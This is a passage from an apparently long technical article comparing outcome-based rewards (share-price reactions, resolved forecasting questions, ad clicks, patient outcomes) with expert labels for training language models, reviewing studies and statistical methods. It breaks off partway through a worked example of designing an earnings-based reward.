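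Chicago Booth's *Text-Reading Machines Can Predict Share Prices* describes a similar result. Ke, Kelly and Xiu learned word scores from the stock returns that followed more than 22 million Dow Jones news articles. A portfolio based on these scores beat one based on scores from RavenPack, the leading vendor of such data. Some of their most influential words, such as "repurchase", were missing from the existing dictionaries.

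Labeling by price reaction also selects words that no expert would. The most frequent positive word on the list is "think", while "believe", "not" and "confident" are negative. These words may reflect how managers talk when business is going well or badly, but they don't make the news good or bad. A model trained on price reactions can therefore predict them well without capturing what causes them.

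### A language model rewarded by same-day returns

The 2026 study *FinSMART* makes the same comparison with language models. It trains Llama-3-8B with GRPO on about 30,000 news articles from 2015 to 2018. The model labels each article positive, neutral or negative, and its reward depends on the company's share price on the day of publication.

The price counts as "up" if the stock rose and also beat the S&P 500 by more than 0.5 percentage points. It counts as "down" if the stock fell and also trailed the index by more than 0.5 points. Everything else counts as "no clear move".

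| Model's label | Price up | No clear move | Price down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | +2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Neutral | −1.0 | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| Negative | −1.5 | −1.0 | +2.0 |

The threshold for filtering out noise is low. With 2% daily noise, chance alone moves a stock more than 0.5 points away from the index on about 80% of days. The rewards also discourage the model from answering "neutral" when it can't predict the direction. If rises and falls are equally common, a model with no useful information gets a higher average reward by guessing a direction than by answering "neutral", unless more than about 53% of articles have no clear move. *FinSMART* presents this reward design as a way to stop the model from answering "neutral" to everything.

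The main competitor is a model by the same three researchers. *FinDPO* (Iacovides, Zhou and Mandic, 2025) trained the same Llama model on existing sentiment labels, using a method that makes the correct label more likely and a wrong one less likely. The next table compares the models on articles from January 2019 to June 2021. It shows the rank correlation between each model's scores and the next day's returns relative to the market, and the Sharpe ratio of a portfolio that each day buys the 35% of companies with the best scores and sells the 35% with the worst.

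| Method | Source of labels | Rank correlation | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loughran and McDonald lists | Experts | 0.029 | −0.28 |
| FinBERT | Human annotators | 0.043 | 0.67 |
| FinDPO | Human annotators and GPT | 0.053 | 1.12 |
| FinSMART | Same-day returns | 0.061 | 1.97 |
| FinSMART, retrained every six months | Same-day returns | 0.065 | 2.41 |

The last row shows the benefit of retraining the model as new prices arrive, which requires no new expert labels.

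### How solid is FinSMART's lead?

A Sharpe ratio measured over T years has a standard error of about 1/√T, which is 0.63 for two and a half years. FinSMART's Sharpe ratio is 0.85 higher than FinDPO's. The two portfolios trade on the same articles, so they share some of the noise in their returns, and the difference would be statistically significant if their daily returns were correlated above about 0.77. *FinSMART* reports neither that correlation nor any standard errors.

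The rank correlations are more precise because each day provides many companies to compare. If about 150 companies were in the news on a typical day (a guess), each correlation would have a standard error of at least 0.003, and the difference of 0.008 would be around two standard errors. That suggests a real but small improvement. A 15% higher correlation probably wouldn't more than double the return without some luck.

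The returns also leave out trading costs, which matter for a portfolio that changes every day. Iacovides and colleagues found in their earlier paper that a cost of 0.05% per trade lowered FinDPO's annual return by 45 percentage points. The same reduction would eliminate FinDPO's 45% return in the newer test. If FinSMART's portfolio turns over as quickly, its annual return would fall from 91.5% to about 46%.

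Look-ahead leakage is another concern. Meta says the training text of its 8-billion-parameter Llama model runs to March 2023, so it covers the whole test period. FinDPO starts from the same model, but its training never rewarded it for remembering prices. FinSMART's training covered a period that the model may also remember, so it could have learned to use its memory. The effect can be sizable. For three of the four models that Yan and colleagues tested, leakage raised the Sharpe ratio of a news-based portfolio by 0.15 to 0.60.

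The two models also differ in more than the source of their labels. FinSMART learned from full articles from the same two publishers as the test articles, while FinDPO learned partly from single sentences and tweets. A GPT model labeled 16,200 of FinDPO's 32,970 texts, and only 4,840 are known to have been labeled by people with a background in finance or business. A clean experiment would have experts label the same 30,000 articles, then train the same model once on their labels and once on labels from price reactions.

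### Articles that describe the price move

*FinSMART* uses same-day returns because they match the tone of the articles far better than next-day returns. For articles from the investing site The Motley Fool, the untrained model's labels correlated at 0.41 with same-day returns and 0.03 with next-day returns. For MarketWatch, a financial news site, the figures were 0.37 and 0.03. *FinSMART* concludes that same-day returns are a richer and less noisy signal.

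Part of the drop would be expected if prices absorb news within a day. However, the correlation of 0.41 is suspiciously high. A correlation that large means an article's tone accounts for 17% of the variation in the day's returns, while García and colleagues could explain only 6.5% of the reaction to earnings calls, which contain much more news than a typical article. When Dehkordi and colleagues gave newer models only news from before the market opened, the correlation with the whole day's move was about 0.04.

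The size of the price moves is further evidence. On The Motley Fool, stocks with positive articles beat those with negative ones by about 5 percentage points on the day of publication, while the gap between good and bad earnings news in MacKinlay's data was 1.6 points. The most likely explanation for the larger gap is that many of the articles report or explain a price move that has already happened.

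If so, much of the reward teaches the model to recognize that "shares plunged" is negative, which it already knew. *FinSMART* avoids the problem in its test by measuring returns from the next day's open, but not in training. The effect of a same-day test is visible in the results for FinDPO. Its Sharpe ratio was 3.41 in its own paper, which appears to have used same-day returns, and 1.12 in the newer test. (The first test also covered more years.)

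A developer who wants to train on same-day reactions would do better with scheduled events, such as earnings calls, than with news articles.

### Each kind of label wins its own test

A test of price prediction favors labels made from prices. García and colleagues and *FinSMART* both scored experts on how well their labels matched returns, which the price-based methods had learned to match.

The reverse happens when human or GPT labels are the standard. Iacovides and colleagues tested FinDPO on texts held back from its three datasets, using the F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and missed cases and has a maximum of 1. FinDPO averaged 0.846, against 0.762 for the earlier model FinGPT. But FinGPT was slightly ahead on the human-annotated sentences (0.879 to 0.865) and on the tweets. FinDPO's whole lead came from the articles that GPT had labeled, where it scored 0.833 to FinGPT's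 0.643.

The circularity is a problem only when a developer uses the price as a proxy for something other than the market's reaction, such as the truth of a claim. Suppose a manager falsely claims on a call that a large customer has renewed its contract, and the shares rise 3%. A price label would mark the claim as good news, which correctly describes the reaction. But the price can't show that the claim is false until the truth comes out, and by then other news will have moved it as well. An expert with access to the company's filings might find the contradiction the same afternoon.

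A price move is also a single number for everything in an announcement, so it doesn't show which of ten arguments was sound or which figure has a copying error. An expert can check each argument and figure separately.

### How often do experts agree?

Experts who disagree can't all be right, so their level of agreement limits how accurate their labels can be. That level depends heavily on the question.

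The human-annotated sentences used for FinDPO and FinBERT come from the Financial PhraseBank, a collection of about 5,000 sentences from news about Finnish companies. For *Good Debt or Bad Debt*, Malo, Takala and colleagues (2013) recruited three researchers and 13 master's students at a business school to judge whether each sentence was likely to have a positive, negative or neutral influence on the share price. These "expert" labels are therefore guesses about price reactions, made without seeing the prices.

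Any two annotators gave the same label 74.9% of the time. They agreed 98.7% of the time on whether a sentence was positive or negative, but only 75.2% of the time on whether it was positive or neutral. Malo and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to the difficulty of telling real good news from "company glitter".

A majority vote removes much of this disagreement. If two annotators agree 75.2% of the time and their mistakes are independent, each is wrong about 14.5% of the time, and a majority of five is wrong only 2.4% of the time. But voting can't remove mistakes the annotators share, and the instructions here caused one. Malo and colleagues told the annotators to ignore anything they knew about the company, so a sentence reporting higher profits would count as positive even if investors had expected more.

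Experts agree more when the question has a checkable answer. In *FAITH* (2025), a study of errors that models make with financial tables, at least two finance experts judged whether each of 1,124 figures could be worked out from the rest of a company's filing. Their agreement was 0.905, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

At the opposite extreme, the five experts in *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025) barely agreed. They rated 1,050 model answers about the annual reports of seven large technology companies, scoring each from 1 to 5 for qualities such as clarity and completeness. Their agreement, measured on a similar scale, ranged from −0.07 to 0.13. It was hardly better for factual accuracy, which one might expect experts to agree on. If nearly all the answers deserved similar scores, these figures exaggerate the disagreement,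 because small differences in taste would account for most of the variation. Still, a model trained on one of these experts' ratings would mostly learn that person's habits.

Experts also make plain mistakes. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) describes annotators who worked full time for several weeks, without time pressure and with instructions to double-check every answer. A review still led to corrections in 67 incomplete records and 15 that contained claims the source did not support. A common error was to mistake one division's figures for those of the whole company.

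### When should a developer trust an expert's intuition?

Agreement among experts doesn't prove that they are right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) looked for a better criterion. Kahneman had documented errors in intuitive judgment, and Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuition worked well, but they agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment with reliable cues to what is going on and enough opportunity for the expert to learn them.

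Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, and researchers later identified the signs they had been using. Stock pickers do not meet the first condition. Kahneman and Klein point out that if public information could predict how well a stock will do, the price would already reflect it. They also cite a review by James Shanteau, which found expertise among accountants and insurance analysts but poor performance among stockbrokers.

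Judging how investors will react to an announcement falls in between. The cues are better than those for picking stocks, since a large earnings surprise tends to move the price, and analysts see the reaction within minutes. But they learn from the same noisy outcomes as a model does. For the average firm, the day's price move contradicts a perfect judge's call 43% of the time, so analysts learn little from experience unless they keep careful records over hundreds of cases.

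Expertise can also be limited to part of a job. Auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists, and he told Kahneman and Klein that auditors may be good at judging hard data, such as unpaid customer bills, but much worse at judging signs of fraud. A developer should ask whether an expert has had good feedback on the particular question rather than rely on a job title. The expert's confidence isn't a reliable guide either, because people often feel just as sure when they have no skill.

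Kahneman and Klein discuss a finding that is encouraging for training on expert labels. In a 1970 study, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality tests, and fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's answers. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were fitted to, because the models applied the clinicians' rules consistently. A language model trained on an expert's labels could surpass the expert in the same way, though it would still inherit any systematic errors.

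### Language models as annotators

Recent language models can produce labels of this kind much more cheaply than people. Nakamura, Tan and Yean, three PhD students in political science, labeled 100 texts from each of 14 published studies for their 2026 paper *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They gave the same instructions to 13 language models and 165 crowd workers. Except for one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other. The crowd workers did substantially worse.

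The models and the coders also tended to disagree about the same texts, and clearer instructions increased agreement among both. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules. GPT-5.5 helped write the instructions, which probably suited it better than most other models, but the findings also held for three studies with original instructions.

These were not finance questions, and the coders weren't specialists in all 14 topics. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) had found a notable gap between models and human experts in fields such as finance and medicine. The newer models may have closed some of that gap, but results from political texts don't show that.

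Disagreement between models is an easy way to find the cases that need an expert. In *FAITH*, three language models judged the same figures as the experts. When two models said that a figure could be worked out and the third said it couldn't, the experts agreed with the third in 23 of 35 cases, so a majority vote would usually have been wrong. Unanimous answers were highly reliable.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence that a label is correct when the models share a mistake. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, language models made the same errors as the annotators, such as confusing a division with the whole company. *Argument Quality Annotation and Gender Bias Detection in Financial Communication* (2025) reports that models rated arguments more consistently than people did, but much of that consistency was between repeated runs of the same model,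 which can give the same wrong answer every time.

### When do outcomes overtake a biased expert?

The choice between outcomes and experts is often a choice between noise and bias. Suppose a developer wants to know how a certain kind of news, such as a product recall, affects share prices on average. An expert's estimate is off by b. The developer could instead average n independent price reactions, each with noise σ. The expected squared error is b² for the expert and σ²/n for the average, so outcomes are better when

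$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} < b^2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n > \left(\frac{\sigma}{b}\right)^2$$

With 3% noise, the average outcome over more than 36 cases is more accurate than an expert whose error is 0.5 percentage points. If the expert's error is 0.1 points, it takes more than 900 cases.

Outcomes can also be biased, for example if companies tend to announce recalls with other bad news. If that bias is a, the condition becomes n > σ²/(b² − a²), and when a is at least as large as b, no number of outcomes is enough. The table uses 3% noise.

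| Expert's systematic error | Cases needed, unbiased outcomes | Cases needed, outcomes biased by 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 points | 9 | 9 |
| 0.5 points | 36 | 38 |
| 0.2 points | 225 | 300 |
| 0.1 points | 900 | Never |

The cases have to be of the same kind, which is often the hardest requirement to meet. A developer may have thousands of announcements but only 20 recalls by carmakers. Adding recalls of food and medical devices provides more cases, but the average may then be wrong for carmakers.

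The cases also have to be independent. If they all share a date and their price moves have a correlation of 0.02, the effective sample size stays below 50 however many cases there are, so outcomes never become more accurate than an expert whose error is 0.1 points.

In practice, the developer doesn't know b. By the sample size formula for 80% power, showing that an expert is biased takes 7.85 times as many cases as beating the expert with outcomes. That is about 280 cases for an error of 0.5 points and 7,100 for an error of 0.1 points. Outcomes can therefore give better labels long before the developer has enough cases to show that the expert is biased.

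If the label is only a direction, an expert stays useful for longer as outcomes accumulate. An expert who thinks recalls cost companies 0.5% when they really cost 1% is off by half but still gives the right label. With an effect of 1% and noise of 3%, you need to average 25 outcomes to get the right sign 95% of the time.

The developer doesn't have to choose one or the other. If experts' errors are as likely to be positive as negative and have a typical size of b, the best combination gives the average outcome a weight of

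$$w = \frac{n}{n + (\sigma/b)^2}$$

and the expert the rest. One expert opinion then counts as much as (σ/b)² outcomes. With 36 recalls and an expert whose typical error is 0.5 points, each gets half the weight, and the typical error of the combination is 0.35 points, lower than either alone. With five recalls, the expert gets 88% of the weight.

### Correcting many cheap labels with a few trusted ones

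Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for combining a large number of cheap labels with a small number of trusted ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). The cheap labels give a precise but possibly biased average, and the trusted labels measure the bias so that the researcher can subtract it:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(X_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big)$$

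Here f(X) is the easily obtained label for case X, Y is the trusted label, N is the number of cases with only f(X), and n is the number with both labels.

Suppose a language model checks whether the evidence supports the reasoning in 10,000 answers, much like the process check in *Trade-R1*, and accepts 82% of them. Experts review another 200 answers chosen at random. The checker accepts 82% of these too, but the experts accept 75%, rejecting 18 answers that the checker accepted and accepting 4 that it rejected. Subtracting this 7-point difference from the checker's rate on the 10,000 answers gives an estimate that experts would accept 75% of them.

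The experts' 200 labels alone would have given the same figure, but with a standard error of 3.1 points. Adding the checker's labels reduces the standard error to 2.3 points, which would take about 350 expert labels to match. The checker's 10,000 labels alone have a standard error of only 0.4 points, but they give a figure that is 7 points too high.

*PPI++* (2023) improves the method by multiplying the cheap labels by a weight λ between 0, which ignores them, and 1, which gives the original formula. The data determine the best value. In the example it is about 0.76, and the 200 expert labels become worth about 375. With plenty of cheap labels, the trusted labels are worth

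$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the cheap and the trusted labels. That correlation is about 0.69 in the example.

The formula also shows why this method does little for stock returns, which a model's judgments hardly predict. If returns are the trusted labels and the model's judgments supplement them, ρ might be 0.1, and 1,000 outcomes would be as informative as 1,010. The method is much better suited to expert verdicts on whether evidence supports a claim, since models already agree with experts on most cases.

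*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of trusted labels a study needs. It warns that researchers who assume cheap labels are as good as trusted ones will plan too small a study.

The trusted labels must come from a random sample. Nakamura and colleagues suggest sending experts the texts on which models disagree, which is a good way to improve the instructions. But the checker probably makes more mistakes on those texts than on others, so a correction based only on them would be wrong for the whole set. A developer can improve the instructions and still get a valid correction by sending experts a larger share of the disputed texts than of the others, and giving each disputed text proportionally less weight in the correction.

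## Are outcomes outside the stock market easier to learn from?

Share prices supply many outcomes quickly, but most of them depend mainly on luck. Developers have also trained models on whether predicted events happened, whether people clicked on an advertisement and how patients fared. These outcomes differ from share prices in how noisy a single case is, how many independent cases there are and how long each outcome takes to arrive. They also differ in whether the developer can randomize the judgment, by picking at random which answer to act on and comparing the results.

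| Outcome | Noise in one case | Independent cases | Delay | Can the developer randomize? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share price after news | High for most companies | Thousands a year, many on shared dates | Minutes to days | No |
| Forecasting question | Moderate, but high when the result is open | Thousands, many about related events | Days to months | No |
| Clicks on an ad | High for one view, low over many thousands | Millions of ads | Seconds to days | Yes |
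| Purchases after an ad | Very high | Millions of people | Days to weeks | Yes |
| Patient's health | Depends on the illness | Thousands of patients | Hours to years | Only in a trial |

The last column separates forecasts from actions. A forecast usually doesn't change the event, so one outcome is enough to score every forecast the model might have given. An ad text or a treatment changes what happens, and the developer sees the result only for the option that someone chose.

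### How noisy is a yes-or-no question?

Betting markets give a rough idea of how predictable such questions are. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with Polymarket's prices on 126 questions. The outcome the market favored occurred 82% of the time. For the average firm, the day's stock price move agrees with a perfect judge of the news only 57% of the time.

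If half of the questions resolve "yes" and the market's probabilities are accurate, its average squared error B also gives the correlation between its forecasts and the outcomes:

$$\rho = \sqrt{1 - \frac{B}{0.25}}$$

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used 1,265 Polymarket questions. Polymarket's squared error on them was 0.151, which gives a correlation of 0.63. A perfect judge of news about the calmest tenth of stocks would reach 0.58.

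That figure includes questions whose market price was already close to 0% or 100%. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) kept only questions priced between 10% and 90%, and the market's squared error rose to 0.189 (a correlation of 0.49). On questions priced between 30% and 70%, it was 0.232 (a correlation of 0.27), which is in the range of ordinary stocks. Forecasting questions are less noisy on average partly because many of them are easy.

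There are also fewer independent outcomes than questions. In the training set that Afifi and colleagues used, 40% of the questions were about politics and 34% about cryptocurrency and finance. The outcomes of ten questions about the price of Bitcoin in the same week depend mostly on the same chance events.

### What did models gain from resolved questions?

In the 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions, each with headlines from before a randomly chosen date. The reward was the negative squared error of the forecast. The model saw each question only once, because it overfit severely when questions were repeated. Its squared error fell from 0.215 to 0.199. Adding 100,000 automatically generated questions and combining seven forecasts per question lowered it only to 0.190, so the extra questions helped less than the first 10,000.

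Ordinary GRPO made the model overconfident here too, with 39% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%. When GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, the share was 8%, but the model sometimes mixed Chinese into its English or wrote gibberish. The researchers added penalties for both.

The table compares this study with two others. The figures for *Future-as-Label* are for the Metaculus questions.

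| Study | Reward | Training questions | Squared error | Calibration error | Market's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | Squared error | 110,000 | 0.215 → 0.190 | 0.089 → 0.062 | 0.151 |
| Turtel and colleagues, *Future-as-Label* | Logarithm | 5,120 | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 | No comparison |
| Afifi and colleagues | Squared error | 2,113 | 0.254 after training | 0.185 → 0.128 | 0.189 |

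Always answering 50% scores 0.25. The model in *Future-as-Label* started out barely better than that, and the one that Afifi and colleagues trained was still slightly worse after training. Its lead over the best of four leading commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0.256, was 0.002. That gap is too small over 265 questions to rank the two, although Afifi and colleagues emphasize that their model beat all four. All five would have done better by answering 50% every time. When the models could see the market price, they scored between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's own score.

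The forecasting company Mantic had a better result with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes training it on about 10,000 questions with the squared error as the reward. The test used a scale on which answering 50% every time scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above Gemini 3 Pro. (Always answering 18.8%, the share of similar questions that had resolved "yes" in the previous tournament, would score 22.3.)

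Mantic's model gained 7 points with research notes and forecasting tools but only 3 without them. More evidence makes more of the outcome predictable, which leaves less noise in the reward. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) also found large improvements from giving models relevant articles, even when the articles were published at least a month before the event resolved. Question quality also matters. *Curating the Future* found that training directly on questions generated from daily news lowered performance, and that only careful filtering made them useful.

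All these models learned from past events. *FutureWorld* (2026) instead trains a model on questions that are still open and adds the reward once the event resolves. This rules out leakage from the training text, but the model may have changed a lot between making the forecast and receiving the reward.

### Better forecasts or better-stated probabilities?

Much of the improvement seems to come from better-calibrated probabilities rather than a better understanding of events. An average calibration error of e adds at least e² to the squared error. In *Future-as-Label*, e² fell from 0.047 to 0.011, which would account for about half of the total improvement of 0.068 in squared error. This estimate is rough because e² is a lower bound both before and after training.

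To separate the two effects, Ye and colleagues collected the articles that their model had found before and after training, then asked several models to forecast from each set. Compared with the earlier articles, those found after training lowered the squared error, summed over the possible answers, by 0.011 to 0.016. When both models used the same articles, the trained model's error was 0.058 to 0.060 lower than the untrained model's. More than half of that advantage (0.035) remained when neither model saw any articles, so the trained model had mostly learned better default probabilities.

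A developer can also correct overconfidence without training the model, by fitting a simple formula that pulls the model's forecasts toward the average. The formula may have only one or two adjustable numbers, so a few hundred outcomes could be enough to fit it. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls for comparing this method with outcome training, using equal data and computing power. If the formula did as well, outcome training would have taught the models little about events.

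None of the trained models has outperformed the market. The 2025 model closed about 39% of the gap between its starting score and Polymarket's. In the tests by Ye and colleagues, the crowd's probability for the actual outcome was, on geometric average, about 2.1 times the model's before training and 1.5 times afterward.

Simulated bets against Polymarket nevertheless made money. The 2025 model earned $52 on bets costing $433, compared with $39 for OpenAI's o1. The $13 difference may be luck, since its standard error would be about $15 if the two models took opposite sides on three questions in ten. The untrained model also made a profit, so some of the money may have come from out-of-date prices in thinly traded markets. A real trader could not have bought much at those prices.

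Chai and colleagues trained the model that came closest to the market by rewarding the quality of its searches, evidence and reasoning, not outcomes. Its squared error was 0.147, compared with 0.221 for the untrained model and 0.134 for the market. Most of the gain came from better note-keeping and from imitating examples, which had already lowered the error to 0.162. With 126 questions, the remaining gain of 0.015 could be chance. Chai and colleagues also found that answers with flawed reasoning were right about as often as answers with sound reasoning, and concluded that outcomes can't reveal such flaws. However, their 150 answers covered only 30 questions, too few to rule out a sizable difference.

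### Market prices as training labels

A developer can avoid most of the noise by training the model to match a prediction market's probability instead of the outcome. Levy (2026) tried both in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*. Small models trained on the market prices of 512 Polymarket questions gave probabilities closer to those prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Models trained on actual outcomes, with Wikipedia as their source of information, ended up answering 50% to every question.

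Levy also tested the idea on school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. One group of models was rewarded based on the correct number. Another was rewarded based on a random outcome, which was 100 with a percentage chance equal to the correct number and 0 otherwise. After 512 examples, the first group was right about 75% of the time and the second about 65%. A model rewarded only for the format of its answers reached 67.5%, so the noisy reward was no better than one with no information about the answer.

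In a note from October 2026, Levy writes that these experiments used GRPO with the division by the standard deviation, which weakens the results for outcomes. The division pushes answers toward 0 or 100, so it could explain the arithmetic result but does not easily explain forecasts of 50%. When there was little useful evidence, 50% may have been the safest answer.

Market prices are still less noisy than outcomes. A single outcome typically differs from the true probability by about 0.39 (the square root of 0.151). If the market price is typically off by 0.10, one price is as informative as about 15 outcomes, and if it is off by 0.05, about 60. But a model trained to match prices learns to imitate the market, including its mistakes. The comparison with Claude also favored Levy's models, because they were both rewarded and tested on closeness to the market price.

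### Training ad texts on clicks

Advertising lets a developer compare two answers under nearly the same conditions. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) used ads for which the advertiser had written several texts but kept the image, title and target audience the same. This lets developers measure directly how an ad performed with different wording, whereas researchers running an event study have to estimate what a stock would have returned without the news.

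Meta, which owns Facebook, had about 7 million such pairs, and each text had at least 2,000 views. Jiang and colleagues used them to train a reward model, which gives each text a score r. The difference between two scores predicts which text gets the higher click rate:

$$P(\text{text 1 wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

On new pairs, the reward model picked the winner only about 57% of the time. Luck accounts for some of the errors. If one text has a true click rate of 3.0% and the other 3.3%, the worse text will come out ahead about 29% of the time when each gets 2,000 views. The labels may also be biased, because Facebook's system favors texts that are doing well and may show the two texts to different groups of people.

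Jiang and colleagues then trained AdLlama, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to write texts that scored highly. They tested it for ten weeks in 2024 on 34,849 US advertisers, randomly assigning each advertiser's writing tool to use either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate selected ads. The click rate was about 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with the other model, a relative increase of 6.7%.

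This is strong evidence that training on clicks helped, because random assignment rules out most other explanations. The size of the effect is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 13%. If the true effect is 6.7%, an identical trial would reach significance only about 59% of the time. If clicks were independent, about 110,000 views of each text would be enough to detect the effect with 80% power. But click rates vary a lot between advertisers, and those with many views influence the result most.

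### Clicks and sales

Advertisers usually want sales, but Jiang and colleagues say they used clicks because purchases are much rarer and therefore noisier. Lewis and Rao (2015) measured how noisy sales are by working with US retailers and brokerages on 25 field experiments, most reaching millions of customers. The standard deviation of individual customers' spending was commonly ten times the average. In the median experiment, the confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. Lewis and Rao conclude that an informative experiment can easily require more than 10 million person-weeks, where a person-week is one person observed for one week.

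Comparing two texts takes even more people than measuring whether a campaign works. Suppose a campaign raises sales by 5%, and a better text makes this effect 6.7% larger. Sales then differ by about 0.34% between the two texts. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 140 million people per text by the usual formula, more than a thousand times the number of views needed when the outcome is clicks.

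Whether clicks are the better guide depends on how closely they track sales. Let r be the correlation between the texts' true effects on clicks and their true effects on sales. Let ρ be the correlation between a measured effect and the true one, which is lower when the measurement is noisier. Clicks are the better guide if

$$r\,\rho_{\text{clicks}} > \rho_{\text{sales}}$$

Suppose pairs of texts typically differ by 6.7% in clicks and 0.34% in sales. With a million people per text, ρ is about 0.99 for clicks and 0.23 for sales, so clicks are the better signal if r is above 0.23. With 100 million people per text, ρ for sales rises to 0.92, and clicks are better only if r is above about 0.92. A proxy is therefore most useful when data on the real goal are scarce.

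Training can also weaken the link between clicks and sales. Among texts written by people, those that attract more clicks may also sell more, but a model can find texts that attract clicks from people who never buy. Jiang and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained for too long. The reward model's scores kept rising while the texts became repetitive or irrelevant, so they used a second reward model and some human ratings to choose an earlier version of the model. Their trial measured clicks, so it can't show how much of the gain turned into sales.

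### Patient outcomes and doctors' labels

In medicine, the usual label is a doctor's assessment. Pierson and colleagues (2021) instead trained a neural network to predict from a knee X-ray how much pain the patient reported. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, the training data contained 25,049 observations of 2,877 people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. The observations are far from independent because the same people were observed repeatedly. If observations of the same person have a correlation of 0.5, all 25,049 carry about as much information as 5,200 independent ones.

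*Assessing Pain Research* reports that the network predicted pain 61% better than traditional measures and accounted for about five times as much of the racial difference in pain as doctors' grades of knee damage did. The X-rays therefore seem to contain information about pain that the grades leave out. Noisy reports from thousands of patients helped to reveal this information, which more grades from the same doctors would also have left out.

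As with the word lists learned from prices, the test favored the label used in training. Doctors' grades describe visible damage and were not designed to predict pain. The network may also use signs of body weight or age that are related to pain but not to the knee.

*Assessing Pain Research* calls the result uncommon, because medical models more often preserve existing inequalities. The choice of outcome can cause this. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* cites a study of an algorithm for allocating health resources, in which using health costs as the measure could disadvantage Black patients. Costs are easy to record, but they depend on access to care as well as illness.

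### Outcomes that nobody observes

Everyone in the knee study could report pain, but many medical outcomes are known only for patients whom doctors chose to test or treat, a problem called selective labels.

Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records. Doctors test the 200 who look most ill, and 60 of them (30%) have a blocked artery. Of the 800 untested patients, 40 (5%) have one too, but nobody finds out. The true rate is

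$$0.2 \times 30\% + 0.8 \times 5\% = 10\%$$

A model that learns only from tested patients will estimate 30%. If the developer counts untested patients as healthy, the model will estimate 6%. Data from more patients would make either estimate more precise but still wrong, because doctors chose whom to test based on signs that are missing from the records.

Testing a random sample of the other patients removes the bias but adds noise. If doctors tested 80 of the 800, they would find about four blocked arteries, and the overall estimate would average 10% with a standard error of about 2 points. Doctors can do this only if the test is safe and cheap enough to give to people who probably don't need it.

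Treatment causes a similar problem. If doctors successfully treat the patients with the worst symptoms, those patients will have good outcomes, and a model may learn that the symptoms are harmless. Finding out what would have happened without treatment usually takes a randomized trial.

Hospital notes have the same gaps. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) turned a large collection of notes into 6,900 examples. Each has a patient's earlier notes, a question about a possible future event, and an answer taken from later notes, which can contain only what the staff looked for and wrote down.

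Selective labels also affect the other outcomes. A question about whether a minister will resign by December can resolve in June only if the answer is "yes", so resolved questions collected in June contain too many resignations. Turtel and colleagues (2025) avoided this in their test set by using only questions due to close by the collection date. On Facebook, only the texts that advertisers chose to run have click rates. Share prices have an advantage here because nearly every listed company has one every trading day, whether or not anyone judged its news.

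### What do the successful cases have in common?

The evidence of success is strongest for AdLlama's click rate and the forecasters' improved probabilities. In both, the model could learn lessons that apply to thousands of cases, such as which wording attracts clicks or how far to trust a confident guess. Noise does little harm to such lessons because nearly every case contains some information about them. The studies provide much less evidence that outcomes can teach a model about rare kinds of events.

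The model's initial calibration mattered too. The model in *Future-as-Label* started with a calibration error of 0.218, and its squared error fell by 0.068. The model in the 2025 study started at 0.089, and its squared error fell by only 0.025, even though it had over 20 times as many training questions. The two studies used different models and tests, but the pattern fits the idea that outcome training mainly corrects overconfidence.

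The successful cases also had recorded outcomes for most of the answers that mattered, and their rewards compared alternatives under similar conditions. It is hard to say how necessary these features are, because researchers are less likely to publish failures such as Levy's than successes.

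## How should an outcome-based reward be designed and checked?

Share price reactions are harder to learn from than clicks or most forecasting questions, so a reward based on them needs careful design. Suppose a developer wants to train a language model to rate the quarterly results of S&P 500 companies, using each stock's market-adjusted return to score the rating. The companies have published about 4,000 sets of results since the model's training data ended two years ago. The developer uses the first quarter's 500 announcements for a pilot, the next four quarters' 2,000 for training and the last three quarters' 1,500 for a final test.

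### Step 1: Write down what the model predicts

Before looking at any returns, the developer writes a specification:

- The model reads the whole press release and the analyst forecasts available just before it came out.
- It states the probability that the stock will beat the S&P 500 over the event window.
- The event window runs from the last closing price before publication to the close of the first trading day on which investors could react.
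- The outcome is the stock's return over that window minus the index's return.

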